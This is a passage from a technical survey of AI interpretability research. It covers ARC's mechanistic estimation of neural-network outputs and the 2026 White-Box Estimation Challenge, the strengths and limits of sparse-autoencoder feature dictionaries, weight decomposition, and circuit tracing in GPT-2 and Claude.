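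Tracking these cumulants takes a lot of computation, however. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 pairs of neurons, 16.8 million triples and 4.3 billion groups of four. Wu and colleagues found a way to store the third- and higher-order cumulants as products of smaller tables, which greatly reduces the computation without changing the result.

### Wide networks with random weights

The three-neuron network is a hard case because it is so narrow. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up hundreds of small, nearly unrelated contributions, so the distribution of the sum is close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues proved that their method benefits from this. One run of a network with n neurons per layer takes about n<sup>2</sup> operations per layer, so sampling reaches a squared error of ε<sup>2</sup> in time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>. Cumulant propagation with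 the smaller tables reaches the same error in time proportional to n/ε<sup>2</sup>, a factor of n less.

The saving applies only if the required squared error is no larger than about 1/n<sup>2</sup>. At a width of 256, that is roughly the accuracy sampling reaches with 65,000 runs. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently large width, and it ignores constant factors, so the real saving at width 256 need not be a factor of 256. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it.

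They used ReLU in their experiments and compared the estimates with the averages from 17 billion sample runs. On the networks already mentioned, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the versions of the method that needed less compute were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants.

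The results on rare events are closer to what ARC needs. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the four-layer networks so that a neuron would output 1 if its total exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the total exceeds 3, which is a rare event. The computing budget allowed 5,695 sample runs, which would usually miss an event with a probability of one in 570,000. With a similar budget, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities that low with a typical error of less than 30 percent.

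All of these networks were untrained, with random weights. Under the matching sampling principle, the explanation was empty because a random network has no special structure to point out. The experiments therefore tested the estimator but not whether anyone can find or use an explanation. The results may also not extend to trained networks, because training creates strong relationships between neurons, which can make high-order cumulants large. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for a two-layer MLP in which only the second layer is trained. In 2025 ARC was developing another method for that case, which uses an explanation recorded during training, and had partly solved the case.

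Even with random weights, errors can build up with depth. At each layer the method drops the cumulants that would take too much computation to track, and the resulting errors feed into the next layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)<sup>K</sup>, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. With third-order cumulants, doubling the number of layers could then multiply the squared error by eight. Sampling avoids this problem because it computes every layer exactly for each sampled input.

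### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, launched a public competition to improve on these methods. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every neuron in its last layer. AIcrowd limits the number of arithmetic operations and compares the estimates with averages from a very large number of sample runs. It also improves the scores of programs that stay well under the limit. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely.

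The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons and allowed plain sampling about 65,000 runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in this phase tended to be variations of sampling. They spread their inputs more evenly than random selection would. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that ran every network on the same fixed set of evenly spread inputs and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

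jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that several teams independently arrived at the same set of 66,048 inputs. One of them proved that, for an idealised, infinitely wide network of this depth, no other fixed set of that size could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02 percent. The leading entries also used some of the network's structure. Many skipped calculations for neurons that were almost always on or almost always off, and one team used a cumulant-like estimate of the first layers to correct its sampling, which cut the squared error by 18 percent. But the same team's fully mechanistic method had about eight times the squared error of using well-placed inputs. Another team, in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, calls its own work on analytic methods "the wrong branch".

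For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help cumulant methods. The ratio of layers to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, so the squared error with third-order cumulants should fall by a factor of about 500 under the conjectured formula. The public scores changed accordingly, as shown in the table (in billionths, lower is better).

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2, September |
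|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Plain sampling | 650 | about 1,200 |
| A published entry using well-placed inputs | 97 | Unknown |
| A published entry using cumulants | 1,650 | 5.4 |
| First place, method unpublished | 18 | about 2.7 |

*Everything we tried* describes the second-phase cumulant entry by 504aldo, who directed the AI model Claude to write all the code. The full third-order method would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation, so 504aldo compressed the information from earlier layers and approximated part of the fourth-order cumulants from the covariances. The entry scored about 200 times better than sampling but ranked about tenth. 504aldo does not know how the leaders' methods work, and found no published work that would explain how they are so accurate with so little computation.

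The first-place entry in the first phase is also unexplained. According to jamesrahenry, its error was lower than any fixed set of 66,048 inputs should allow. The organisers had removed two entries that scored even better, and no published technique could account for their accuracy.

The published entries therefore suggest that well-placed inputs work best for deep, narrow networks, while reading the weights works best for wide, shallower ones. A separate experiment by jamesrahenry is consistent with this. A simple analytic method stopped beating plain sampling at fewer than 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, at about 32 layers in those 256 wide, and at 48 or more in those 1,024 wide. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026. One contestant says the winners will be announced on November 15, but no final results appear to be public yet. The final ranking depends on a new set of networks,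 so it may differ from the public scores.

### The missing definition

ARC's conjecture depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Without the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic, the principle would be true but uninteresting, because ordinary sampling already satisfies the limits on time and error, which ARC derived from it. The summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but someone would have to define "mechanistic" first.

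ARC's rule of thumb, which it says is not entirely correct, is that a method is mechanistic if it avoids random or pseudorandom sampling. The contest exposed a problem with this rule, because a program that runs the network on a fixed set of evenly spread inputs and averages the results uses no randomness but still extrapolates from examples. ARC can still recognise most mechanistic methods, which is enough to guide research but not to prove or refute the principle. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* also leave a separate prize for the best idea to ARC's judgement.

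### Hidden structure, and watching it form

The main form of the principle also implies only that an explanation exists. Finding it could be impossible in practice, because someone can scramble a program so that it still works but nobody can work out how in a reasonable amount of time. For example, a network's outputs might look like fair coin tosses but come out as 1 only 49 percent of the time, because of a secret key that its designer used to build it. About ten thousand sample runs would reveal the imbalance. An explanation that included the key could be short, but someone with only the weights might need longer than the age of the universe to find it.

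ARC replies that the explanation should be built during training. Anyone who watches a person multiply two 300-digit primes knows the factors of the product, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product alone in a reasonable time. Similarly, an algorithm that had access to each of the designer's steps would have the key. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". ARC conjectures that for every training procedure there is an explaining procedure that receives the same random seed, can follow every step, and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

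Watching training can also reveal facts about the finished network that its structure doesn't explain. Suppose a training procedure generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. Nothing in that network's structure explains its high average, but the explaining procedure has access to training and can include the selection in its explanation. The estimator then has to use this information without checking it. ARC accepts this because the conjecture would still guarantee accuracy on average over the randomness of training. If the estimator had to check the explanation, ARC would multiply its allowed running time by the size of the weights, which would be infeasible for a model with a trillion parameters.

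The reply works well against a designer who scrambles a program they understand. It is less convincing for ordinary training, in which nobody understands the program at any stage. Each step changes the weights to lower the loss, and a record of the steps might be as hard to interpret as the result. The reply also doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model without a record of its training. ARC suggests that structure might always make the weights compressible, so an explaining procedure could look for a compressed version during training. ARC says it is unclear whether the procedure could find one quickly enough.

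ARC has not proved either version of the principle. Even for MLPs with random weights, Wu and colleagues do not know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the network is very deep or very narrow. ARC expects random recurrent networks, the type used in AlgZoo, to be much harder than MLPs, because they apply the same weights at every step and interesting structure can arise by chance. Language models add further difficulties because their weights are trained and their inputs are real text, which has no simple mathematical description.

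Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, describes two bets behind this programme in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they have found in simpler computations. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the network, and he gives this a less than even chance. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

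## Dictionaries of features in large language models

ARC's estimates have so far worked only for untrained networks and very small trained ones. Researchers who study real language models have mostly started instead by trying to rewrite a model's activations as features people can recognise. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Even a perfect dictionary of features would only list what a model represents, without explaining how the model computes it.

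### Rewriting one activation

To rebuild an activation x, an SAE adds up the directions d<sub>i</sub> of its features in proportion to their strengths f<sub>i</sub>. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write this as

- f<sub>i</sub>(x) = ReLU(e<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>)
- x̂ = b + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x) d<sub>i</sub>

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the lists e<sub>i</sub> and d<sub>i</sub> and the constants b<sub>i</sub> and b to minimise the average of

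‖x − x̂‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x) ‖d<sub>i</sub>‖.

The first term is the squared error. The second is a charge for every feature in use, and λ sets the price.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, (1.7, 1.8, 0.6), and an SAE uses two features to rebuild it, with both directions of length 1 and b equal to zero:

| | |
|---|---|
| "A place in France", direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), strength 2 | (1.6, 1.2, 0) |
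| "A question", direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), strength 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Rebuilt activation | (1.6, 1.8, 0.8) |
| Error | (0.1, 0, −0.2) |

The squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A third feature pointing exactly along the error could remove it but would add 0.11 to the penalty, so training would leave the error in place. The penalty also pushes strengths below their true values. Lowering the first strength from 2 to 1.9 raises the squared error to 0.08 but cuts the penalty by 0.05, which lowers the total by 0.02. Templeton and colleagues believe this effect, called shrinkage, significantly harms SAEs. Many newer SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features, a design known as TopK.

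### The large dictionaries of 2024

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or word fragment), and together they explained at least 65 percent of the activations' variance (their variation around their average). About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

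The researchers thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They expected that finding all of them, in every layer, with the methods of the time would take much more computation than training the model had.

Two weeks later, OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for a late layer of GPT-4, of which only 7 percent were dead. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested the dictionary by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and running the rest of the model as usual. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2 percent on a more common measure, which compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the whole residual stream to zero. Zeroing the stream harms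 the model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

### Dictionaries since 2025

More recent work has extended dictionaries to more layers without making them larger. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of dictionaries from Google DeepMind that covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Most of its SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and the largest have a million. Some span several layers, because a model can spread one feature across layers, and an SAE trained on a single layer would capture only part of it. The paper still lists how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

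Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's description can be a poor guide to what the feature does. Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. By this standard, two features seemed to be about the colour green, and both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

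They then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the members of each group by how likely they were to change a particular answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.46 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Its score improved to 0.36 when it also saw the words each feature promoted and the later features connected to it.

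The volume of output is another obstacle. Because an SAE analyses one token at a time, even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes an SAE trained on the model's activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the new features as a description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But the new features were less specific. The judge picked the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time when using them, compared with 95 percent when using ordinary features.

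### The unexplained remainder

Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct its "dark matter". It shrinks as dictionaries grow, but apparently not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries, and it fit much better when it included a constant term for error that remains at any dictionary size. For 32 active features per token, the formula gives an unexplained share of about 30 percent with 16 million features, 25 percent with 1.6 billion, and 20 percent with infinitely many. Allowing 128 active features lowers the last figure only to 18 percent. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that larger dictionaries alone won't eliminate the error.

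Gao and colleagues suggested that the constant might reflect noise or some other structure that SAEs can't capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such structure in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used a linear formula to predict each number in an SAE's error as a weighted sum of the numbers in the original activation. If the dictionary merely lacks some features, such a formula should recover much of what is missing. It accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the errors, depending on the SAE.

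In the middle layers, the remaining, "nonlinear" error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active features per token did not change. New SAEs reconstructed this error less accurately than the linear part, and the features they learned from it were less interpretable. The nonlinear error also damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

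Some of the remaining error may still be explainable. It fell when the SAE could use more features per token, and when Engels and colleagues used the output of SAEs from earlier layers to help predict it. Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so users could at least learn where a dictionary is likely to fail.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If SAEs recover the units that a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same layer should find the same features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes. Some features from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one when added to it, so the smaller one was incomplete. Others largely duplicated features the smaller one already had. Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the directions in another SAE's dictionary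 and found that many features of a large dictionary were combinations of features from a smaller one, and so were not basic units.

Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other SAE pointed within about 45 degrees of it. This is a close match, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Only 30 percent of features were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent in a smaller dictionary from Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Even after nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Many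 of these had convincing explanations, so a single run misses features that people would find meaningful.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Removing unstable features did far less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. Explanations of unstable features mentioned word fragments 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

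The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of the activations, although their individual directions differed. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same field even if one measures distances north and east and the other measures them north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. In that data, 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 reliably, but a direction from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

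This reply is reassuring about GPT-2, but less so about large models. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and their dictionary for Llama was eight times as large. Their test was also stricter, because it compared the encoder weights that detect a feature as well as the feature's direction. The type of SAE matters too. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, the older type, which is trained with a penalty on activation strength, had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for a TopK SAE with similar sparsity.

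### Untrained networks and random directions

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how easy its features are to explain. A language model writes a short explanation of each feature, and a score measures how well the explanation predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both with their trained weights and with random numbers in their place. In the largest model, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained one. Scores fell to about the level of chance only in a separate control that kept the trained weights but replaced the input words with random noise.

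The SAEs may have been right about the random networks. A random network can still pass on the identity of the word it is reading, so "active on the word *lion*" may accurately describe one of its features. It is a mistake, though, to treat a high score as evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Other measures did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, whereas those from trained networks responded to a wider variety in later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability across runs also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one, in which few features reappeared reliably.

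Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. On a model with 2 billion parameters, their restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on several standard tests:

| | Restricted | Ordinary |
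|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of explanation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restriction left these features only partly random, because a direction 37 degrees from a random one can still get more than a third of its squared length from training. Even so, the results show that the tests can barely distinguish a dictionary trained under this restriction from one trained without it.

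Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. If real models are similar, dictionaries will tend to miss rare features, which may include the ones most relevant to rare failures.

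### Features on curves

An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, but some information in networks has a different shape. The modular-addition network described earlier places numbers around circles. Engels and colleagues also cite evidence of circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) describes geometric structure behind a language model's performance on a counting task.

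An SAE can approximate a circle only by dividing it into separate features. Suppose a model represents a quantity as a point on a circle, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. With 12 evenly spaced directions, the SAE misses about 7 percent of the squared length of the worst-placed points. With 60 directions, it misses only 0.3 percent, but the dictionary now lists 60 apparently separate features, and nothing in the list indicates that they form a circle or that the model may compute by moving around it. Rotating all the directions by the same small angle would give an equally good dictionary, so nothing makes different training runs find the same one.

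Curved features could thus explain part of the disagreement between dictionaries, and perhaps some of the dark matter. A possible remedy is to look for groups of features that share a region and describe the shape they form together. Gerasimov and colleagues found encouraging evidence for this approach, since the regions were much more reproducible than the individual features. They caution that they have not shown that curvature explains every unstable feature in a real model.

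### Decomposing the weights

Some researchers now divide up a model's weights instead of its activations. They reason that the weights do the computing, whereas a dictionary of activations only describes the intermediate results. The first versions of this approach, called parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025 and worked mainly on toy networks. In April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues) applied an improved version to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

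The method writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces, W ≈ Σ<sub>c</sub> u<sub>c</sub>v<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>. Each piece measures how far the incoming activation points along one direction, v<sub>c</sub>, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, u<sub>c</sub>, to the output. In the invented model from the first section, one piece might detect "a place in France" and add to the score for "French". Removing this piece would make no difference on a text that doesn't mention France.

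The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Removing the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, must also leave the model's output unchanged. This is stricter than requiring the output to stay the same when they are all removed at once. If two pieces cancel each other out, for example, removing both has no effect but removing only one changes the output, so the method has to count both as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues can't test every combination, so they try random ones and also search for the most damaging ones.

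The researchers obtained about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. With only the needed pieces, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 percent of its training computation. Other ways of removing pieces gave figures from 8 to 27 percent. The result is similar to the 10 percent for GPT-4, although that figure came from decomposing one layer rather than nearly the whole model. These percentages exaggerate the drop in performance in some respects, since the model's loss after 12 percent of its training computation was only about 8 percent higher than its final loss.

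The pieces seem less arbitrary than SAE features. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly stricter count), whereas related dictionaries of activations grew almost in proportion to the number of entries available. The method also revealed computations that earlier units of analysis had split up. For example, one pair of pieces made several attention heads attend to recent words, a behavior that researchers might have attributed only to the head that does it most. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited some weights by hand, and the model's predictions of words for emotions changed as they intended.

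However, the pieces did not fully meet the strictest requirement. With the damaging combination found by a 20-step search, the model still produced partly sensible text. With the one found after 160 steps, its predictions bore almost no relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches is not necessarily desirable, but they do not treat the problem of faithfulness as solved.

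In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the approach to larger models by tying each piece of the weights to a feature of the activations and training the pieces to reproduce the output of one table of weights, not of the whole model. They tested it on three models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. In each test, an AI judge saw four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and had to find the odd one out. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the judge succeeded 62 percent of the time with the new method and 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing, with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

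That comparison favours a method designed for single tables of weights. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because it gave mixed or worse results. Their pieces are therefore easier to understand, but there is less evidence that the model computes with them. For these tests, they decomposed only one table of weights in each model, and Qwen-3-8B has more than 200. The largest language model that researchers have decomposed nearly in full still has only 67 million parameters, about 15,000 times fewer than a model with a trillion.

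## Circuits in language models, found after training or built in by it

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a model arrives at an answer, which a list of its features, or of the pieces of its weights, doesn't do. Some trace one behaviour through an ordinary trained model. Others train a new model with so few connections that its circuits are easy to follow.

### Who gets the drink?

The best-known early circuit comes from GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". On 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the other 99.3 percent of the time.

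The model solves the task by ruling out the name that appears twice. It does this in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some attention heads attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
2. At the last word, "to", other heads pick up this signal and reduce the attention that later heads give to "John".
3. Those later heads, called name movers, therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

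Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the prediction. They took the part of a head's output that affects the prediction directly and replaced it with the value from a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names. If this narrowed the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John", the head had been helping. They then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and so on back to the start of the sentence. They also checked whether name movers promote the names they attend to. In more than 95 percent of cases, the name was among the five words the head promoted most, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

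The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name by a less direct route, and a few lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit could do the task as well as the whole model, and whether it left out any heads the model uses or included any unnecessary ones. The circuit did much better than a simpler one but failed the hardest tests.

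The circuit also left out the MLPs. Ablating any one of them, except the first, did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task, so they contribute something that the circuit doesn't explain. The circuit doesn't explain why the model predicts a name at all either, because the replacement sentences also called for a name there. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 percent, so much of its prediction concerned a choice that the circuit doesn't cover.

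Later work revised some of the details. Wang and colleagues thought the heads passed on the position of the repeated name, but researchers who applied SAEs to the attention layers concluded that the model tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of the circuit more finely and found redundant paths that earlier studies had missed.

### Circuit tracing

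An attention head is a large unit that may do different jobs in different texts. In 2025, Anthropic published a method that uses features as its units and explains one prediction at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then offering to customers. The method has six steps:

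1. Train a replacement for the MLPs. The replacement is a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that takes an MLP's input and imitates its output with a few active features. In Anthropic's version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.
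2. Correct its errors. For the prompt under study, the researchers add back the difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitation. These corrections are called error nodes, and nobody can interpret them.
3. Freeze the attention. The researchers record how much each head attends to each position in the prompt and treat those amounts as fixed.
4. Calculate the links. With the attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, words in the prompt and error nodes. The resulting network of contributions is the attribution graph.
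5. Simplify the graph. A program removes the parts that have little influence on the answer, and the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.
6. Test the graph on the original model. The researchers suppress or boost a group of features and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The contribution of one feature to another is A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s→t</sub>, where a<sub>s</sub> is the strength of the earlier feature and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the weight of the connection. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 from a "state" feature and 0.4 from error nodes. Its total input is 3, and the share from error nodes, about 13 percent, is unexplained.

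Without the corrections, the replacement is a rough copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model on prompts where the model's prediction was right but not very confident, and the replacement predicted the same token only half the time. With the corrections, its output always matches the model's exactly, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. That match is no evidence that the replacement and the model work in the same way, which is why the tests in the last step matter.

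### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to activate "say Austin" features, as expected if Claude works out the state and then recalls its capital. The other consists of direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", as expected if Claude has memorised the association.

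Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and Claude answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude continue with something other than a capital. The researchers then traced the same question about Oakland and found the "California" features. When they put these in place of the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

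The swap is strong evidence that Claude represents the state and uses it to choose the capital, but it doesn't show how much of the answer normally comes from the shortcut. The tests were also fairly lenient. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried the change at several layers, and reported the layer with the largest effect. Some effects on intermediate features were bound to agree with the graph because the procedure holds part of the model fixed, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

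The transcoder itself may exaggerate shortcuts. Because its features can contribute to many layers, it can skip steps that the model performs one after another. In one comparison, a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which Anthropic's version merged into the first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that behaved the same way. This bias would tend to hide the "Texas" step rather than invent it, but it might account for part of the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

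### How often circuit tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The published cases are successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

Some graphs fail because too many of their nodes are error nodes. In one case, Claude refused a malware request whose spelling and capitalization were scrambled. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of that kind. If so, the method is likely to do worst on unusual inputs, which matter most for assurance.

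A graph can also omit the effects of inactive features. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. To explain why Claude made up an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found such cases by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an invented one, but choosing that comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

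The labels on the features are another source of error. Addition is one of the few tasks where the researchers could check them thoroughly, by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one group of features to work out the last digit from 6 + 9 and another to estimate the size of the total. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Claude answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, as if they had been 6 and 6, but Claude answered 91. Before seeing the full set of sums, the researchers had also mislabelled many features, for example by mistaking a feature for "6 + 9" for one that covers any sum ending in 5. They expect worse mistakes with vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

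Even a correct graph applies to only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word can appear. They also tried to map the connections between features for all inputs, but found most of that map hard to understand. Many of the strong connections never affect the model's behaviour, because they join features that are never active together.

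The influence of one feature on another in a graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. But when the researchers changed a feature in both the real model and its replacement, the effects were similar one layer later and increasingly different after that.

Reading the graphs takes a lot of work too. Removing nine-tenths of the nodes usually loses only about 20 percent of the explained behaviour, but the remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a way for a language model to group and label the nodes, which the researchers tried on 15 graphs from a single model.

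### Adding attention

Frozen attention caused some of the most basic failures. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph linked the first "Sally" to the answer but didn't show why the model had attended to that word.

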